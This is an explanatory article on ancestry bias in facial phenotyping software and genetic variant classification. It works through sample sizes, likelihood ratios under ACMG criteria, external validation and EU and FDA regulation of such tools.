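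A facial study that admits only patients with a confirmed diagnosis has this gap too. To find 60 children with a definite diagnosis at the rates in the hearing-loss study, a team would have to test about 160 children if they were White or Asian, and about 580 if they were Black or Hispanic.

DNA test results have also been wrong because the underlying data lacked diversity. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) traced errors in testing for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can kill young athletes. Between 2005 and 2007, a Boston laboratory told seven patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, that they had one of two variants it considered harmful or presumably harmful. Both variants were benign. The studies that first linked them to the disease had only 85 and 100 controls and did not explicitly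 include people of African ancestry.

More Black controls would probably have prevented this, because a variant that turns up regularly in healthy people is unlikely to cause a rare disease. If a share *p* of the gene copies in a population carry the variant, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* people, who have two copies each, is

1 − (1 − *p*)²ⁿ

For one of the two variants, *p* is 1.57% in Black Americans and 0.0122% in white Americans. The chance of finding it in a sample of 100 controls is about 2% if all are white and 96% if all are Black. Manrai and colleagues calculate that a sample of 200 controls would have had a 50% chance of including the variant even if only 20 of them were Black.

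A false result of this kind affects the whole family. Relatives with the harmless variant may have years of heart checks and give up sport, while relatives without it are falsely reassured. Variant databases have since become more accurate, according to *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (2023). But *Genomics of pediatric cardiomyopathy* (2025) still reports fewer known harmful variants in people of African ancestry.

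### Negative controls from the same population

Local controls would have revealed the false alarms in the Congolese experiment, just as Black controls would have revealed that the heart variants were harmless. After retraining, Face2Gene put Down syndrome in its top ten for 85% of African patients who did not have it. A developer willing to tolerate a false alarm rate of 10% could have discovered the problem by testing five such patients. The test would produce at least three false alarms 97% of the time if the true rate were 85%, but less than 1% of the time if it were 10%.

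In South Africa, the D-Score flagged 58% of the children whom clinicians did not consider dysmorphic. Testing it on about 20 such children as controls would have been enough to reveal the problem. If the highest acceptable rate were 20%, a tool with exactly that rate would flag eight or more of the 20 children only 3% of the time, so that result would be a clear warning. At a true rate of 58%, it would occur about 97% of the time.

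Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of telling a false-alarm rate of 10% in one population from 20% in another, researchers would need about 200 controls from each. They can easily find that many healthy children, but children with other syndromes, who provide a stricter test, are scarcer.

Controls can't reveal missed diagnoses, so they would not have exposed Face2Gene's original failure in Congo, its low top-10 accuracy in South Africa or the gap in GMDB. But they could give doctors the false-positive rate of each suggested syndrome, which *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)* recommends telling users. A rate measured mostly on White controls might mislead a doctor in Kinshasa or Bangkok, so the software would need to show which population the rate came from.

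### Results by ancestry, and why 20 or 30 patients are too few

Geneticists were reporting the performance of DNA tests by ancestry years before Face2Gene appeared. Palomaki and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the recommended US test for cystic fibrosis carriers would identify 78% of white couples in which both partners are carriers, but only 42% of such African American couples. Because the disease is also about six times rarer among African Americans, a screening program would have to test about 11 times as many African American couples as white couples to find one at risk. Doctors and health officials could use these figures when deciding whom to test.

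A fair test of facial software compares groups on disorders that both share. In the Congolese experiment, this comparison exposed Face2Gene's original error with only 19 African and 20 Flemish patients because the gap was so large (37% against 80%). In GMDB, it reversed the apparent advantage of African patients and put European patients ahead. Confirming that gap would take about 105 images per group, but the comparison had only 14 African and 32 European images. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 9-point lead for African patients to a 44-point lead for European patients.

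A small study can detect a very large gap in accuracy but can't rule one out. Suppose a program is known to be right for 90% of European patients, and a new study finds that it is also right for 90% of African patients. The table shows how much lower its true accuracy for African patients could still be.

| African patients tested | Correct | 95% interval for true accuracy | Largest compatible shortfall |
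|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% | 22 points |
| 30 | 27 | 73–98% | 17 points |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% | 8 points |
| 200 | 180 | 85–94% | 5 points |

A program could match its European accuracy in a sample of 20 African patients and still fail almost a third of African patients overall. Reports of "no significant difference" from samples this small are therefore weak reassurance. A better approach is to state the largest acceptable gap beforehand and recruit enough patients to rule it out. If true accuracy is 90% in both groups, a study needs about 140 patients per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 percentage points.

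### Outside clinics and the mix of disorders

A test at a clinic that supplied no training data can reveal problems that a random split of the developers' own photographs will miss, and it doesn't always need many patients. If Face2Gene's accuracy for supported syndromes is 91% in the developers' test and 61% in South Africa, a study of 18 children has about a 90% chance of detecting the drop. The 79% accuracy in the Berlin benchmark is a fairer baseline, and a study would need about 45 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 79% to 61%.

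The outside clinic also has to serve a different population. A test in Berlin of software developed in Bonn would show whether the software depends on one hospital's cameras and habits, but it would reveal little about how well the software works for African patients.

A drop in accuracy at an outside clinic can have several causes, and case mix is the easiest to correct for. Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, corrected for it when testing Eye2Gene, a program that uses retinal scans to suggest which of 63 genes is responsible for a patient's inherited eye disease. They trained the program at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and tested it at five other clinics. For each clinic, they calculated the top-5 accuracy to expect if the program recognized every gene as well as it had at Moorfields.

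| Clinic | Patients | Expected top-5 accuracy | Actual top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 390 | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Liverpool | 156 | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Bonn | 129 | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Tokyo | 60 | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| São Paulo | 40 | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| All five | 775 | 87.9% | 87.9% |

The expected figures suggest that Eye2Gene scored 70.4% in Tokyo because the patients there had genes that are harder to recognize. Without those figures, the score would look like a failure on Japanese patients. The correction also explains why Eye2Gene was more accurate at the outside clinics than at Moorfields, where it scored 77.8%.

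The Tokyo result is reassuring but far from conclusive. With only 60 patients, the interval for accuracy runs from about 57% to 81%, so the true accuracy there could be 14 points below the expected figure. Pontikos and colleagues found no significant differences between ethnic groups, but only about 1% of their test patients were Black.

In South Africa, the same correction would remove the part of Face2Gene's shortfall caused by hard syndromes. The rest could still reflect age or photograph quality as well as ancestry, and the calculation leaves out disorders that the software can't name. In GMDB, the correction can't be applied to 15 of the 29 African test images, because they showed disorders with no European test images to compare with. The Congolese experiment compared patients with a single syndrome, so it needed no correction.

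### How a facial score becomes evidence about a DNA variant

Laboratories sort the variants that sequencing finds into five classes, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). They use guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published in 2015 with another US professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology. One criterion, PP4, applies when the patient's features closely match a disorder with a single genetic cause. A study cited in *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* (2024) found that nine laboratories applied PP4 less consistently than any other criterion. A measured score of the match could therefore improve on personal judgment.

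Later work turned the guidelines into arithmetic. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic, and laboratories can count the evidence in points:

| Strength of evidence | Points | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

*ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* (Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) starts from a 10.2% probability that a variant is pathogenic, or odds of 0.114. Six points of evidence multiply the odds by 81, to 9.2. This is a probability of 90%, enough to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic". Ten points raise the probability to 99%, enough for "pathogenic".

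To use a facial score in this system, a laboratory needs a cutoff and the likelihood ratio of a score above it. Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz (2023), in *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines*, calculated one for GestaltMatcher and Cornelia de Lange syndrome. They chose the cutoff using 341 patients with the syndrome and 341 with others, then tried it on 36 new patients of each kind. Of those with the syndrome, 32 scored above it. For the others, the results list 36 below the cutoff and a starred 1 above it, which makes 37. Presumably none of the 36 scored above the cutoff, and the team added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is then

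(32 / 36) / (1 / 37) = 33

which counts as strong evidence. But no false alarms among 36 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The ratio would then be about 9, and the evidence only moderate. The ratios for two other syndromes, 5 for Coffin-Siris and 2.5 for Smith-Magenis, come from 11 and 4 patients and as many controls. Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz present all three as illustrations.

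In *Leveraging Next-Generation Phenotyping in Dysmorphology to Support Variant Interpretation in Mowat-Wilson Syndrome*, Hsieh, Todd and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a four-year-old with suspected Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which causes intellectual disability and a distinctive face. The child had a variant in the responsible gene that neither parent carried. GestaltMatcher ranked the syndrome first. Three of the child's four photographs reached the cutoff for moderate evidence, and the fourth reached only the cutoff for supporting evidence. An earlier preprint, *Leveraging next-generation phenotyping for ACMG classification from VUS to likely pathogenic*, reports that the team reclassified the variant from "uncertain significance" to "likely pathogenic". The abstract of the journal version does not include that statement.

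The disagreement between photographs is a question of analytic validity, and it could decide a diagnosis. If the other evidence for a variant came to four points, any one of three of these photographs would raise the total to six, or "likely pathogenic", while the fourth would raise it only to five, or "uncertain". A laboratory that tried several photographs and used the highest score would overstate its evidence. It could avoid this by deciding beforehand to use, for example, the average score.

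### Why a cutoff from one population may mislead in another

Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz drew their controls at random from GMDB, where Lesmann and colleagues report that most patients are European. In other populations, the cutoff could miss true cases or admit false ones, because GestaltMatcher scores a patient by similarity to the nearest patient with the syndrome. An African child with the syndrome may score too low if the gallery has no African patient with it. If the gallery has several, an African child with a different disorder may score too high, partly because of shared ancestry.

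Suppose 60% of patients with the syndrome in some population score above the cutoff, and so do 20% of other patients. The true likelihood ratio is 3, but the laboratory uses the published 33 and awards four points. If a variant already has two points from other evidence, the total is six, and the laboratory reports it as "likely pathogenic" with a probability of 90%. The actual probability is

0.114 × 4.3 × 3 = 1.47 to 1, or about 60%

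Four in ten such reports would be wrong, instead of one in ten.

It is feasible to check locally whether a score above a cutoff is moderate evidence. If 89% of patients score above the cutoff, as in the test on Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 13 local controls without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the evidence is at least moderate. Showing that it is strong would take 62 such controls. Both figures are based on a known rate of 89%, so a real study would also need local patients with the syndrome. The controls should be people with other disorders, since laboratories have to interpret those patients' variants.

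This kind of calibration would have revealed the Congolese false positives. After retraining, a top-ten ranking for Down syndrome had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, well below the 2.08 needed for a single point. The D-Score's ratio of 1.3 in South Africa would also have been too low. But before retraining, Face2Gene could have passed such a check while missing 12 of the 19 Africans with Down syndrome, because the few positive results it gave were reliable.

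ClinGen, the consortium that refines these criteria, limits how much a misleading match can affect a variant's classification. Its guidance caps the combined score for PP4 and evidence from how the variant is inherited in the family at five points, because a matching appearance points to a gene but not to a particular variant in it. Biesecker and colleagues also base the weight of PP4 on diagnostic yield, which is how often testing has found a pathogenic variant in patients with the same features. A yield of 68% is worth four points, and a yield of 33% is worth two. To use a facial score under this guidance, a laboratory would therefore need to know the yield among patients who score above the cutoff.

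Yield can differ between populations, as it did for hearing loss. If yield is low in a population because few researchers have studied its variants, PP4 would carry less weight there, making those variants even harder to classify.

Using the face to classify variants also makes molecular confirmation less independent. *Identification of the DNA methylation signature of Mowat-Wilson syndrome* lists PP4 among the evidence for each of the first nine patients, though the other evidence was sufficient to give their variants the same classes. But if a GestaltMatcher score determined the classification and the patient then entered a test set as a confirmed case, the test would partly compare the software with its own earlier output.

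### Re-testing after each update

An accuracy figure applies to one version of the software, and both Face2Gene and GestaltMatcher keep changing. Testing every new version on the same patients and controls would have exposed the Congolese false alarms before release, and as few as five controls could have been enough. Re-testing only patients with Down syndrome would have shown only improvement. The original errors in Congo, South Africa and GMDB did not come from an update, so comparing versions would not have revealed them.

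Re-testing the same patients takes fewer people than comparing separate groups, because each person is compared with themselves. Suppose that after a software update, 14% of all patients change from correctly to incorrectly diagnosed and 4% change the other way, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Re-testing would need about 140 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while separate groups would need about 290 patients each. The 20 Flemish patients in the Congolese experiment were too few for either method.

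The test photographs also have to stay out of the training data. Much of DeepGestalt's training set has come from doctors' uploads, so anyone who re-tests Face2Gene through the ordinary app should first make sure that FDNA will not train on the test cases.

### What rules and professional bodies required by late 2026

In the European Union, software that its maker intends for diagnosis is a medical device, and the maker must have clinical evidence that it works. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to use suitably representative data, look for bias and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These duties are directly relevant to ancestry bias, but they did not yet apply in late 2026. A timetable from the law firm Cooley shows that amendments moved the date for AI in medical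 devices from August 2027 to August 2028. A separate proposal from within the European Commission would exempt such devices from the high-risk rules. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes it as still under negotiation in May 2026.

Amendments to the EU AI Act could help researchers sooner. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they are now in force and extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. Developers can't measure accuracy by ancestry without a record of it, and European privacy law treats ethnic origin as sensitive.

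The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyzes medical images. Cooley (2023) explains that the FDA's final guidance on decision-support software defines "medical image" broadly, covering more than pictures from medical scanners. A photograph that a doctor takes to look for a syndrome would probably count.

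FDNA states that it does not hold confirmed FDA clearance for Face2Gene. FDNA's *Digital Front Door with AI‑Image Analysis & Risk Assessment* calls Face2Gene an informational tool for licensed professionals that does not provide a diagnosis. But FDNA advertises that Face2Gene ranks syndromes to help doctors build a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions they consider. Regulators look closely at intended use, and helping to build that list is part of making a diagnosis. Face2Gene therefore probably counts as a medical device in both jurisdictions, although no regulator appears to have published a ruling on it.

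GestaltMatcher does much the same job, so the same reasoning applies. It appears to have no FDA clearance or European certification on public record. EU law applies lighter rules to devices that hospitals make and use themselves, provided they don't pass them on to other institutions. Those rules might cover GestaltMatcher's use in Bonn, but probably not a web service for doctors elsewhere.

An FDA review could have raised the question of ancestry. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* summarizes what the agency required of a program that estimates delivery dates from images. The developer had to show that the program worked in the intended patient population, using an independent test set and a calculated sample size. A similar requirement for Face2Gene would have meant that FDNA had to either test the software on patients from many populations or restrict the population for which it offered the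 software.

Professional guidance covers how to weigh a match between patient and disorder more fully than how to validate the software that produces it. British guidelines, for example, let a team of specialists raise PP4 to moderate evidence for a variant in the main Cornelia de Lange gene if the patient has certain facial and other features. Goel, Dudding-Byth and Kamien (2026), in *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, call for AI tools to have calibrated outputs, evidence from the setting in which doctors will use them, and the ability to withhold an answer when appropriate. Their review is non-binding advice from three clinical geneticists. No professional body appears to have required accuracy figures by ancestry or tests on local controls before clinics use facial phenotyping software.
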